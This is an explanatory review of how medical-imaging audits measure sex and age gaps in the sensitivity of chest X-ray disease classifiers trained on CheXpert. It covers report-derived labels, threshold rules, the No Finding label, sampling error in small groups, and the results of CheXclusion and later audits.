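# Sex and Age Gaps in the Sensitivity of Chest X-ray Classifiers Trained on CheXpert

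## What is CheXpert, and how is sensitivity compared between patient groups?

CheXpert is a public dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients of Stanford Hospital in California. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) presented it as a standard benchmark for computer models that detect disease in X-rays, and it has become one of the most widely used datasets in the field. Several research groups have since tested whether models trained on it miss disease more often in women than in men, or in some age groups than in others.

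These audits usually compare sensitivity, which is the share of images labelled with a finding that the model also calls positive. If a model catches 80% of the collapsed lungs in men and 70% of those in women, the sensitivity gap is ten percentage points. These figures also depend on how the images are labelled and how high a score must be to count as a positive call. In most CheXpert audits, a text-reading program labels the images and the researchers set the minimum score.

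### Labels drawn from reports

Irvin and colleagues gathered X-ray examinations performed between October 2002 and July 2017 at inpatient and outpatient centres, along with the radiologists' reports. Each examination, or study, can include several images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, count 191,014 frontal images and 32,444 side views.

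Irvin and colleagues labelled nearly all of these images with a report labeller, a program that turns the text of a radiologist's report into labels, instead of having radiologists look at the images again. The program searches the Impression, the part of the report where the radiologist sums up, for phrases from a list that radiologists drew up by hand. It then applies grammatical rules to each mention. "No evidence of" a condition makes the mention negative, "may represent" makes it uncertain, and a mention that no rule catches counts as positive. Finally, the program combines the mentions of each finding into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. A finding with no mentions gets a blank.

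There are 14 labels. Twelve are pathologies:

- enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest)
- cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart)
- lung lesion
- lung opacity
- edema (fluid in the lungs)
- consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material)
- pneumonia
- atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue)
- pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall)
- pleural effusion (fluid around the lung)
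- other pleural disease
- fracture

The thirteenth label, "Support Devices", covers tubes, pacemakers and similar devices. The last is "No Finding", which the labeller marks positive when it has classified no pathology as positive or uncertain.

Irvin and colleagues give an example of a report that describes a normal heart outline, a diffuse lung pattern that could be infection or long-standing scarring, old rib fractures, and no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax. The labeller marks lung opacity and fracture as positive, pneumonia as uncertain and four other findings as negative, and leaves the other seven labels blank.

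Blanks are in fact the commonest value for most findings. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, a re-release of the dataset with the reports attached, give the counts by image. Four findings show the range:

| Finding | Positive | Uncertain | Negative | Not mentioned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pleural effusion | 86,174 | 11,629 | 35,425 | 90,234 |
| Cardiomegaly | 26,996 | 8,095 | 11,126 | 177,245 |
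| Atelectasis | 33,385 | 33,725 | 1,326 | 155,026 |
| Pneumonia | 6,042 | 18,771 | 2,806 | 195,843 |

Most audits reduce these four values to two. In *CheXclusion* (2020), the first large audit of such models by age as well as sex, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues merged "negative", "uncertain" and "not mentioned" into a single negative label. Larrazabal and colleagues had also counted uncertain labels as negative in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). A 2026 paper, *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, describes grouping uncertain with negative mentions as "established practice".

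After the merger, only about 6% of the images that count as negative for cardiomegaly have a report that rules it out. For pneumonia, the figure is just over 1%. A radiologist who saw a large heart would often mention it, so a report that doesn't mention one is some evidence that the heart is normal, but weaker evidence than a report that rules out cardiomegaly.

The merger also changes what sensitivity measures. Sensitivity is calculated only from positive images, so overlooking a "possible pneumonia" does not lower it. This excludes about three quarters of the images with a positive or uncertain pneumonia label. The exclusion is harder to defend for atelectasis, because Irvin and colleagues found that a model trained to treat uncertain atelectasis as present did significantly better against radiologists' own readings than one trained to treat it as absent. They suspected that radiologists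 who use phrases like "possible atelectasis" usually think it is present.

Researchers can instead leave out the doubtful labels. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) does this with MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection from a Boston hospital, and uses only the definite positives and negatives. This leaves between 12,448 and 81,015 usable images per finding, out of 230,697.

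### The make-up of the dataset

Images of women make up 40.6% of CheXpert and images of men 59.4%. By age, 0.9% of images are of patients aged 0 to 20, 13% of those aged 20 to 40, 31% of those aged 40 to 60, 39% of those aged 60 to 80, and 16% of those over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report these figures in *CheXclusion* but describe them as proportions of patients. Yang and colleagues count 90,833 images of female patients among 223,458, which is the same 40.6%, and Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) state in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* that the percentage refers to images.

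The share of women among patients is probably higher. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, used a CheXpert subset of 42,884 patients. Women made up 45% of the patients (19,261), but only 41% of the 127,118 images were of women, because men averaged about 3.2 X-rays each and women about 2.7. Audits generally score each image separately, so a patient with twenty X-rays counts twenty times, and the results are weighted towards people who needed many.

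Counting by image makes particular sense for age, because CheXpert gives the patient's age at each examination and the same person can move from one age band to the next. Yang and colleagues find only 103 images from patients aged 0 to 18, so the 0-to-20 group consists almost entirely of people in their late teens or just turned 20. Clinicians assigned the sex recorded in CheXpert, according to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), while patients in MIMIC-CXR reported their own.

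### From an image to a positive call

The standard model in this literature is DenseNet-121, an image-recognition network with 121 layers. Irvin and colleagues compared four designs and got their best results with this one, and most later audits also used it.

The image enters the network as a grid of brightness values, 320 by 320 pixels in the original work and 256 by 256 in the audits by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Each layer transforms the output of earlier ones. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the last two steps. Just before the end, the network has reduced the image to 1,024 numbers, called features. A final prediction layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each of the 14 labels. This gives 14 sums. A sigmoid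 function squeezes each sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88 and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. The 14 scores need not add up to 1 because the task is "multi-label", meaning that one patient can have an enlarged heart, an effusion and a pacemaker at once.

During training, the software compares each score with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The error is −log(score) for a positive label and −log(1 − score) for a negative one. For a positive image, the error is about 0.1 if the score is 0.9 and 2.3 if the score is 0.1. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues gave their models only the images, without the patient's sex or age.

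To turn the model's scores into yes-or-no predictions, researchers choose a threshold for each finding and count every image that scores above it as positive. A threshold of 0.5 is rarely suitable. When under 3% of the training images are labeled with a finding, as with pneumonia, the model tends to give low scores even to images that show it.

Researchers set the threshold by different rules. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest F1 score on a held-out set of images. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. It equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of that figure, the false alarms and the misses. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also used F1. Glocker and colleagues, in *Algorithmic encoding*, instead chose the threshold at which 20% of all images without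 the finding were classified as positive. The same set of scores can therefore yield quite different sensitivities in two studies, so their sensitivities are not directly comparable. All these audits used one threshold per finding for all patients, regardless of sex or age.

### The measures, with an example

Suppose a model has read 1,000 X-rays for pleural effusion, 400 from women and 600 from men. The counts are invented.

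| | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| All images | 400 | 600 |
| Labelled with effusion | 100 | 200 |
| – called positive | 70 | 160 |
| – called negative (missed) | 30 | 40 |
| Labelled as lacking effusion | 300 | 400 |
| – called positive (false alarm) | 45 | 80 |
| – called negative | 255 | 320 |
| **Prevalence** | 25% | 33% |
| **Sensitivity** | 70% | 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 15% | 20% |

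Prevalence is the share of a group's images that have the finding (100 of 400 for women and 200 of 600 for men). Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of those images that the model classifies as positive. It is 70% for women (70 of 100) and 80% for men (160 of 200), so the sensitivity gap, women minus men, is −10 points. The false positive rate is the share of images labelled as lacking the finding that the model classifies as positive (45 of 300 for women and 80 of 400 for men). Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

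The model misses more men than women here, 40 against 30, because more men have an effusion. But a woman with an effusion is more likely to be missed than a man with one. Overall accuracy would not show this gap, since the model is right on 81% of the women's images and 80% of the men's. Its lower false positive rate in women offsets the larger share of effusions it misses, as does the larger share of women's images without an effusion, 75% against 67%.

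AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two images with an effusion score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.2, the image with the effusion scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an image with an effusion and one without, so the AUROC is 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers sensitivity from one half to zero but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

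Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, showed CheXpert images to general-purpose commercial models and asked for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence rating. In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest AUROC for edema of the three models tested (0.836) but a sensitivity of only 0.043, flagging about 32 of the 750 images labelled with edema. Its confidence ratings ranked the images well, but it answered "yes" far too rarely, which AUROC alone would not have shown.

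The sex gap is the difference in sensitivity between the two sexes. For the five age bands, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in *CheXclusion* subtracted the median of the five sensitivities from each band's sensitivity. If the bands had sensitivities of 50, 60, 70, 75 and 80%, their gaps would be −20, −10, 0, +5 and +10 points. Unless there are ties, this method puts two bands below zero and two above, however small the differences, so a negative gap means little until its size is known.

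### Why "No Finding" reverses the terms

For thirteen of the labels, a positive call means that something is there. For "No Finding" a positive call means that the patient looks healthy, and the usual terms change their meaning. A false positive on "No Finding" is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, in *Underdiagnosis bias*, define the underdiagnosis rate as exactly this false positive rate:

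underdiagnosis rate = images labelled with some disease but called "No Finding" / all images labelled with some disease

Suppose 900 of 1,000 images carry some disease label and the model labels 180 of those 900 "No Finding". Its underdiagnosis rate is 20%. It detects that something is wrong in the other 720, so its sensitivity for any finding is 80%. These two rates always add up to 100%. The ordinary "sensitivity" on the "No Finding" label, by contrast, is the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears. When it is low, the model wrongly flags too many healthy patients, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call overdiagnosis.

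This makes published tables easy to misread. Yang and colleagues use "underdiagnosis" for the false negative rate (one minus sensitivity) when the label is a disease, and for the false positive rate when it is "No Finding". Both rates measure missed disease. The threshold rule in *Algorithmic encoding* sets the false positive rate at 20%. For effusion, this limits false alarms but does not fix sensitivity. For "No Finding", it fixes the underdiagnosis rate for the whole population, so the results can only show how that rate differs between groups, such as women and men.

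Sensitivity for any finding is also a more lenient measure than sensitivity for a particular one. If a model misses a pneumothorax but detects an enlarged heart, it may still not label the image "No Finding", and the image then counts as a success. The network also doesn't force its outputs to agree. "No Finding" has its own weights and threshold, so a model can label an image both healthy and positive for effusion.

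Two papers define the "No Finding" label, which marks an X-ray as healthy, differently. Under the original rule of Irvin and colleagues, an X-ray doesn't get the label if any pathology is even uncertain. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe the label as positive whenever no disease is positive. An X-ray whose report mentions only a possible pneumonia would count as diseased under the first definition and as healthy under the second.

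### Expert labels and random splits

Radiologists labelled some of CheXpert's images by eye. The validation set has 234 images from 200 studies, each of a different patient. Three board-certified radiologists read each study, and their majority vote is the label. The test set has 500 studies from 500 other patients. Eight radiologists read these studies. The majority vote of five is the label, and Irvin and colleagues compared the other three with their model. Their best model reached AUROCs on this set from 0.85 for atelectasis to 0.97 for pleural effusion.

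500 patients is a small sample for comparing groups. If 200 of them are women and 40% of those women have an effusion, sensitivity in women is estimated from about 80 cases. A measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, which is as large as many of the gaps an audit might be designed to detect. If a finding is rare, only a handful of the women might have it.

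Most audits set aside a large random part of the main collection and test on its automatic labels. In both their papers, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues divided CheXpert into 178,352 images for training, 23,022 for choosing settings and 22,274 for testing, with no patient in more than one part. Glocker and colleagues tested on 38,240 images. Yang and colleagues instead compared a model with radiologists on 666 images from the expert-labelled test set.

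With 22,274 test images, the margin of error on women's sensitivity for effusion shrinks to between one and two points, if we ignore that some patients appear more than once. Small groups would still have few positive images. Patients under 20, for example, would account for about 190 images, and if they had pneumonia labels at the average rate, about five would be positive, so detecting one more or one fewer would change their sensitivity by 20 points.

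A random split also takes its test labels from the same program that labelled the training data, so a model that has learned the program's mistakes can score well by repeating them. Glocker and colleagues add in *Algorithmic encoding* that such a test set inherits the imbalances of the training data. If the women in the collection differ from the men in age or in how often they have a disease, the test set will contain the same differences, and a gap in the results may come from them as well as from the model.

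## How large were the sex and age gaps in the first large audit?

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that the sensitivity of their CheXpert models differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points between women and men, and by an average of 27 points between the age bands with the highest and lowest sensitivity. Both averages measure the size of the gap, regardless of which group had the lower sensitivity. Sensitivity was lower for women on seven of 13 findings and for men on the other six. Three of the five age bands, the two youngest and the oldest, tied for the worst record. The study therefore found sizeable differences, but no clear tendency to miss disease in women or in older patients.

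### How the audit worked

The team wanted to know whether the models met a fairness standard called equality of opportunity. This standard requires sensitivity to be equal across groups, so that patients who have a disease are equally likely to be diagnosed correctly whatever group they belong to.

They trained DenseNet-121 networks separately on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and NIH ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health), and then on all three together. Each network started with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team tried several settings, kept those with the highest average AUROC, and trained four more networks with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its random choices. Networks with different seeds end up slightly different. Each CheXpert result is the average of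 five networks on a test set of 22,274 images.

The paper's 95% confidence intervals come from the same five networks. They measure how much the results vary with randomness in training, but not how much the results would vary with other patients, because all five were tested on the same images.

The CheXpert networks had an average AUROC of 0.805, ranging from 0.668 for enlarged cardiomediastinum to 0.898 for support devices. The team checked overall performance first because poor performance alone might produce gaps. They found their NIH results similar to the best published ones, but could not make the same comparison for CheXpert because the published figures covered only five labels and 200 images.

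They set the threshold for each finding to the value that gave the highest F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that if a model's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach. A finding with a best F1 of 0.4 gets a threshold of 0.2, and no finding gets one above 0.5. The paper also showed that if a model can't recognise a finding at all and gives every image the same score, the rule labels every image positive. Such a model would have a sensitivity of 100% in both sexes and no gap, so a small gap isn't always a good sign. The rule also doesn't depend on how the missed cases are divided between groups.

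For each label, the team then calculated the sex gap in sensitivity (women minus men) and the difference between each age band's sensitivity and the median of the five bands. They summarised each label by the distance between its most and least favoured groups, then averaged these distances over the labels. For age, this distance is the highest of the five sensitivities minus the lowest, because the median cancels out.

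The paper's wording leaves unclear what its average sex gap of 6.2 points in CheXpert measures. The paper gives each sex its own gap, equal in size but opposite in sign. If women are 5 points below men, their gap is −5 and the men's is +5, which are 10 points apart. If the team averaged the distance between the two gaps, the real difference between women and men averages 3.1 points, not 6.2.

### Women and men

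The published results for the four sets of models are as follows:

| Trained and tested on | Average sex gap | Smallest | Largest | Women lower on |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| CheXpert | 0.062 | 0.000 (edema) | 0.139 (consolidation) | 7 of 13 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.072 | 0.011 (edema) | 0.151 (enlarged cardiomediastinum) | 10 of 13 |
| NIH | 0.190 | 0.001 (mass) | 0.393 (cardiomegaly) | 8 of 14 |
| All three | 0.045 | 0.001 (effusion) | 0.105 (pneumonia) | 4 of 7 |

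The counts in the last column leave out "No Finding" but include support devices, which aren't a disease.

Women have the lower sensitivity on more than half of the findings in every row, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe them as "universally the least favored subgroup". On CheXpert, though, women are lower on seven of the 13 findings, which is the most even split possible with an odd number. One of the 13 is edema, where the gap rounds to zero. If edema is among those seven, leaving it out gives women the lower sensitivity on six findings and men on the other six.

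The average gap doesn't show whether the model favours one sex either, because it ignores the direction of each gap. If sensitivity is 6 points lower for women than for men on one finding and 6 points higher on another, the average gap is 6 points, although the model favours neither sex overall. Measured sensitivities are also almost never exactly equal, so even a model with no real gap would have an average gap above zero.

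Some of the individual gaps are probably real, though, including the 13.9-point gap between the sexes for consolidation. *Apples-to-apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) found this label on 6.12% of CheXpert images when counting uncertain labels as negative, as the audit did. At that rate, the test set would have about 1,360 images with the label, some 550 of them of women. If sensitivity is near 50%, the difference between the sexes has a margin of error of about 5 points, so even half the published gap would be outside it. The true margin is somewhat wider because some patients appear more than once, and the largest of 14 gaps is always partly due to chance. Later researchers tested such gaps against chance more formally.

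MIMIC-CXR gives better evidence of a disadvantage for women, for whom sensitivity was lower on ten of 13 findings. But if each finding were an independent coin toss, one sex would come out lower on at least ten about 9% of the time. Lopsided counts are more likely than that because the findings aren't independent, since one image often shows several of them.

In the NIH data, the average gap was three times as large as in CheXpert, and the gap for cardiomegaly reached 39 points. Sensitivity was lower for women on eight of the 14 findings, a nearly even split much like CheXpert's. NIH has about half as many images as CheXpert, so its gaps are more subject to chance.

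The finding with the largest gap differs in all four rows, so a result for consolidation at Stanford does not reliably predict the result for consolidation elsewhere. The three hospitals also see different patients. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the NIH hospital treats more complicated cases, CheXpert has more tertiary cases (patients who need specialised hospital care), and the MIMIC-CXR images come from an emergency department.

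### Age groups

For each age band, the team counted the findings on which its sensitivity fell below the median:

| Age band | CheXpert (of 13) | MIMIC-CXR (of 13) | NIH (of 14) | All three (of 7) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–20 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 20–40 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 40–60 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 60–80 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Over 80 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average distance, highest to lowest band** | 0.270 | 0.245 | 0.413 | 0.215 |

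Falling below the median on seven of 13 findings is unremarkable for an age band, since the average in CheXpert is 6.4. In a single network, two of the five bands normally fall below the median on each finding, so the average would be about five findings per band. The CheXpert average is probably higher because the team averaged the gaps over five networks, and a band that is the median in one network and slightly below it in another ends up with a slightly negative average.

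The ranking of the age bands also differs between datasets. Patients aged 20 to 40 share the worst count in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR but have the best in NIH. Patients aged 60 to 80 have the best count in MIMIC-CXR and the worst in NIH. Those over 80 share the worst count in CheXpert but fall below the median on only four findings in MIMIC-CXR. The youngest band is the most consistent, with the worst or joint worst count in three of the four columns, but it also has the fewest CheXpert images.

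These counts of findings don't measure the size of the gaps. An age band could fall below the median on only a few findings and still be far below it on each of them. The CheXpert counts are nearly neutral on whether models miss more disease in older patients, and the MIMIC-CXR counts lean toward models missing less disease in older patients.

The largest age gap in CheXpert, 0.604, is on the "No Finding" label, so it concerns healthy patients whom the model fails to clear. A gap of 60 points would arise, for example, if the model cleared 80% of the healthy patients in one age band and 20% in another. The patients it failed to clear might face unnecessary follow-up. The same group studied the opposite error, calling sick patients healthy, in a 2021 paper.

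This gap is too large to be due to chance alone. Even if the smallest band had only twenty healthy images in the test set, the margin of error for its sensitivity would be about ±22 points. Removing "No Finding" from the 14 labels lowers the average distance between the highest and lowest age bands from 0.270 to about 0.244.

### Why the age figure is larger than the sex figure

The age gap of 0.270 is the difference between the highest and lowest of five groups, while the sex gap of 0.062 compares only two. The difference between the extremes tends to grow with the number of groups, so these figures don't show that age matters four times as much as sex.

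If sensitivity varied just as much between age bands as between the sexes, the age figure would still be about twice as large, because the range of five values tends to be wider than the range of two. The University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, a standard table used in factory quality control, gives the expected range of two random values from a normal distribution as 1.128 standard deviations, and of five values as 2.326. An average sex gap of 6.2 points would therefore correspond to an age figure of about 13.

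Small groups widen the range further. Under 1% of CheXpert images are of patients aged 0 to 20, or about 194 of the 22,274 in the test set. If consolidation is as common among them as in the whole dataset, about 12 of those images have the label, and each one that the model catches or misses changes the age group's sensitivity by 8 points. The true number of labeled images is probably lower, because the share of images with consolidation fell from 6.12% to 5.63% when Badawy and colleagues reweighted CheXpert to match the younger patients of the NIH dataset.

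Suppose that a model detects half of all consolidations in every group, so that no real gap exists. With the numbers of images above, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 2 points between women and men, and about 15 points between the age bands with the highest and lowest measured sensitivity. Leaving out the youngest band, which has 12 images, would reduce the age gap to about 6 points. Averaging over five networks doesn't help, because all five are tested on the same 12 images.

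Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem affects fairness audits in general. They examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the highest value minus the lowest, and in their simulations all six overstated the true differences. For one of them, the variance, they derived the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

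Sampling variance is the squared standard error of a group's result, and it grows as the group shrinks. Lum and colleagues also tested a model that predicts income from census data. They compared eight age bands, the smallest of which held 0.1% of the people. The model's sensitivity appeared to differ between age bands with high statistical certainty, but after correcting for sampling error, they could no longer rule out equal sensitivity across the bands.

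In the NIH results, the largest gap in sensitivity between age bands for emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue, is 1.00, meaning the networks caught every case in one band and none in another. A band with only one or two cases could easily produce this gap, and only about 1% of NIH images are of patients over 80.

A real gap can just as easily go undetected in a small group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes planting a 15-point gap in a subgroup, using data other than medical images, and checking how often a statistical test could confirm it. The test succeeded in about 9% of runs with the subgroup size set at 5, and in about 95% with it set at 120. The paper recommends treating a group that is too small to test as "unresolved", which seems the right description of most CheXpert results for patients under 20. The results for people over 80 are more reliable because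 that group accounts for 16% of the images, or about 3,570 in the test set.

### The link with each group's share of cases

Larrazabal and colleagues had suggested that sex gaps come from training data with too few images of one sex. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues looked for a related pattern by comparing each group's share of the positive images for a finding with its gap on that finding. If the share matters, people aged 60 to 80 should have their most favorable gaps on the findings where they make up most of the cases.

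They calculated 33 such correlations across all the groups and datasets, including race and type of insurance in MIMIC-CXR. To limit false positives from so many tests, they divided the usual significance limit of 0.05 by 33 and accepted only p-values below 0.0015. Six correlations met this limit, all of them positive. Five were for age bands and none were for sex. The only one from CheXpert was for patients aged 60 to 80, with a correlation of 0.853. In that band, the share of cases statistically accounts for about 73% of the variation in the gap across labels.

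The paper's abstract concludes that the gaps "are not significantly correlated with a subgroup's proportional disease burden". It would be fairer to call the link inconsistent, because the test was very hard to pass. Six correlations passed, one of them only barely, at 0.766. With the same number of labels, a correlation of 0.7 would have failed, although most researchers would call it strong. Most of the correlations the team listed were also positive.

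Still, the share of cases doesn't fully explain the gaps. In the NIH data, women make up the same share, 45%, of the images with consolidation, of those with nodules and of those with pneumothorax. Yet sensitivity was 15.5 points lower for women than for men on consolidation, 7.9 points lower on nodules and 4.7 points higher on pneumothorax.

This kind of correlation also cannot show what would happen if a hospital collected more images of women. A group with a large share of the cases gives the model more examples to learn from, but it may also have the disease more often. To separate these two effects, researchers have to change the training data and measure the gaps again.

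### Training on three datasets together

The networks trained on all three datasets had the smallest average gaps, 0.045 for sex and 0.215 for age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that combining large datasets reduces the bias from how each one was collected, and they propose it as a way to make models fairer.

This comparison is imperfect because the pooled average covers only the eight labels that all three datasets share, while the CheXpert average covers 14. The excluded labels include enlarged cardiomediastinum, which had the largest sex gap in MIMIC-CXR. The team also tested the pooled networks on pooled images. A tenth of the combined collection is about 70,800 images, and about 1,700 of those are of patients aged 0 to 20, compared with 194 in the CheXpert test set. With more images of young patients, chance adds much less to the measured age gap, so the gap would shrink even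 if the pooled networks treated these patients just as the CheXpert networks did.

Pooling data from more hospitals can leave some patients worse off. *When More is Less* (2023) examines chest X-ray models trained on data from two hospitals, with patients grouped by hospital and by whether they had the disease. Adding the second hospital's data sometimes lowered accuracy in the worst-off group, because the model could pick up misleading differences between the hospitals. This result doesn't contradict *CheXclusion*, because the groups are not based on sex or age. A direct test for CheXpert would run the pooled and CheXpert-only networks on the same Stanford images and compare their sex and age gaps on the eight shared labels.

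## Do later studies and newer models find the same gaps?

As in *CheXclusion*, performance in most later studies differs more between age groups than between women and men. These studies do not show that models consistently miss more disease in women. In a 2025 audit, a network trained on CheXpert had a lower AUROC but slightly higher sensitivity for women than for men. A newer kind of model, tested on CheXpert in 2023, missed pneumothorax more often in women and pleural effusion more often in men. Several newer results are worst for younger patients, although the most striking, an AUROC of 0.597 for patients under 40, comes from only about 270 X-rays.

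### The 2025 audit of public datasets

In September 2025, Rafferty and Rajan published an audit of CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, NIH ChestX-ray14 and the Spanish dataset PadChest. They trained models separately on each dataset to recognise cardiomegaly, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and "No Finding". For CheXpert, they treated the "lung lesion" label as lung cancer.

They used only PA views, which are X-rays taken from back to front, usually with the patient standing. They also discarded some images from the most common classes. This left 14,180 CheXpert images. They used 80% of these for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. Men made up 65.6% of this sample and patients under 40 made up 19.1%.

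To compare patient groups, they used DenseNet-161, a larger relative of the network in the earlier audits, and chose the threshold for each label by F1, as in *CheXclusion*. The CheXpert results are averages over the six labels:

| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 0.798 | 0.783 | 0.570 |
| Men | 0.853 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Under 40 | 0.597 | 0.784 | 0.270 |
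| 40 to 64 | 0.883 | 0.912 | 0.733 |
| 65 and over | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.488 |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the model performed better on men in all three datasets for which they had the patients' sex. AUROC, F1 and specificity were higher for men in all three, but sensitivity was higher for men only in NIH, by 8.2 points. It was higher for women by 3.3 points in CheXpert and 4.6 points in PadChest. The CheXpert test set had about 1,420 images, which gives the 3.3-point difference a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

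The women's lower AUROC in CheXpert therefore shows up mainly as false positives. Averaged over the six labels, the model wrongly gave a label to 43% of the women's images that lacked it, against 20% of the men's. But one of the six labels is "No Finding", and a false positive on that label means the model classified a sick patient as healthy. The averages don't show how much of the 43% comes from that label.

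The audit attributes the gaps to the number of patients from each group in the training data. This explanation fits CheXpert, where about two thirds of the images are of men, but not PadChest, where women make up 52.9% of the images and still have the lower AUROC (0.913 against 0.958). The AUROC gap in CheXpert may also be specific to the audit's model or selection of images, since *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 models on CheXpert and found no significant sex difference in AUROC in any of them.

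The age gaps are larger. Compared with patients aged 40 to 64, sensitivity was about 13 points lower in patients under 40 and 12 points lower in those 65 and over. Since sensitivity was nearly the same in these two groups, the much lower AUROC in patients under 40 reflects more false positives, not more missed findings.

### Why the under-40 figure is so low

An AUROC of 0.597 is only a little better than guessing. At the chosen thresholds, the model flagged 78% of the images from patients under 40 that had a label and 73% of those that lacked it, so a positive result was almost no help in telling whether an image had the label.

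The small number of young patients explains part of this. A tenth of 14,180 images is 1,418, and 19.1% of those, about 270, are from young patients. If the findings were as common in the young as in everyone else, about 23 of these images would have the pneumonia label, and the margin of error for the pneumonia AUROC would be about ±0.13. Averaging over six labels reduces the margin to about ±0.04, which is far too small to explain a fall from 0.883 to 0.597.

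But the findings probably aren't spread so evenly. Enlarged hearts, for example, are rarer in young people, and the average gives each label the same weight however few cases it has. If the test set had three young patients with an enlarged heart and the model happened to rank them badly, with an AUROC of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the six-label average would fall by 0.1.

In each of the three datasets, the smallest age group had the lowest AUROC. That group was the under-40s in CheXpert and PadChest (0.682) and the over-65s in NIH (0.612). Chance would raise a small group's AUROC about as often as lower it, so the low result in all three datasets lends some support to the audit's explanation that the models had too few such patients to learn from.

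Another model tested on NIH images doesn't show the same collapse, however. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.795 to 0.812 for patients aged 60 to 74 and 0.798 to 0.814 for those aged 75 and over, depending on image resolution. Both ranges are about the same as for patients aged 40 to 59. Patients under 40 again had the lowest AUROC, at 0.749 to 0.770, but this was only about 0.05 below the 40-to-59 group. The under-40 figures are based on 8,411 images, and *CLARiTy* links the drop to several diseases being less frequent at that age. A modest disadvantage for younger patients therefore seems more credible than a near-total failure.

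Wrong labels could also lower the measured sensitivity for a group in which disease is rare. Suppose the report labeller wrongly marks 2% of the images without pneumothorax as positive. If 10% of a group really have a pneumothorax, about 15% of the group's positive labels are wrong. If only 2% have one, about half are wrong, and even a perfect model would seem to miss about half the cases.

In the audit, two radiologists each reviewed 120 CheXpert images, 20 for each of the six labels, and agreed with the label in 49% and 50% of cases. They agreed less often for pneumonia (35% and 15%) and pneumothorax (20% and 40%). At least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of these. The error rate for CheXpert as a whole may be quite different, because the sample had equal numbers of images for each label. Rafferty and Rajan didn't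 break the results down by age.

There are two further reasons for caution. The researchers discarded images from the common classes before splitting the data, so the test images aren't a random sample of Stanford's patients. The model's sensitivity on the whole CheXpert test set, 0.708, is also lower than in any of the five groups, which is odd, though possible with averages over several labels if different groups do badly on different labels. Yang and colleagues counted about 30,800 CheXpert images of patients aged 18 to 40, so a much larger test of the under-40 result would be feasible.

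### A foundation model against a CheXpert-trained network

The models described so far were pretrained on ordinary photographs, then trained on the dataset used to test them. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on many images, whose features other researchers reuse for particular diagnoses. This appeals to hospitals with little data of their own, because they need to train only a small classifier on those features.

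In *Risk of Bias*, Glocker and colleagues compared a chest X-ray foundation model with a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert. The foundation model's developers had pretrained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India and the rest from the United States. Outside users could send in images and receive the features the model computed, but they could not change the network, so the researchers trained three classifiers on these features. One had a single layer, one had three hidden layers and one had five. The researchers trained these classifiers and the DenseNet on the same 76,205 CheXpert images.

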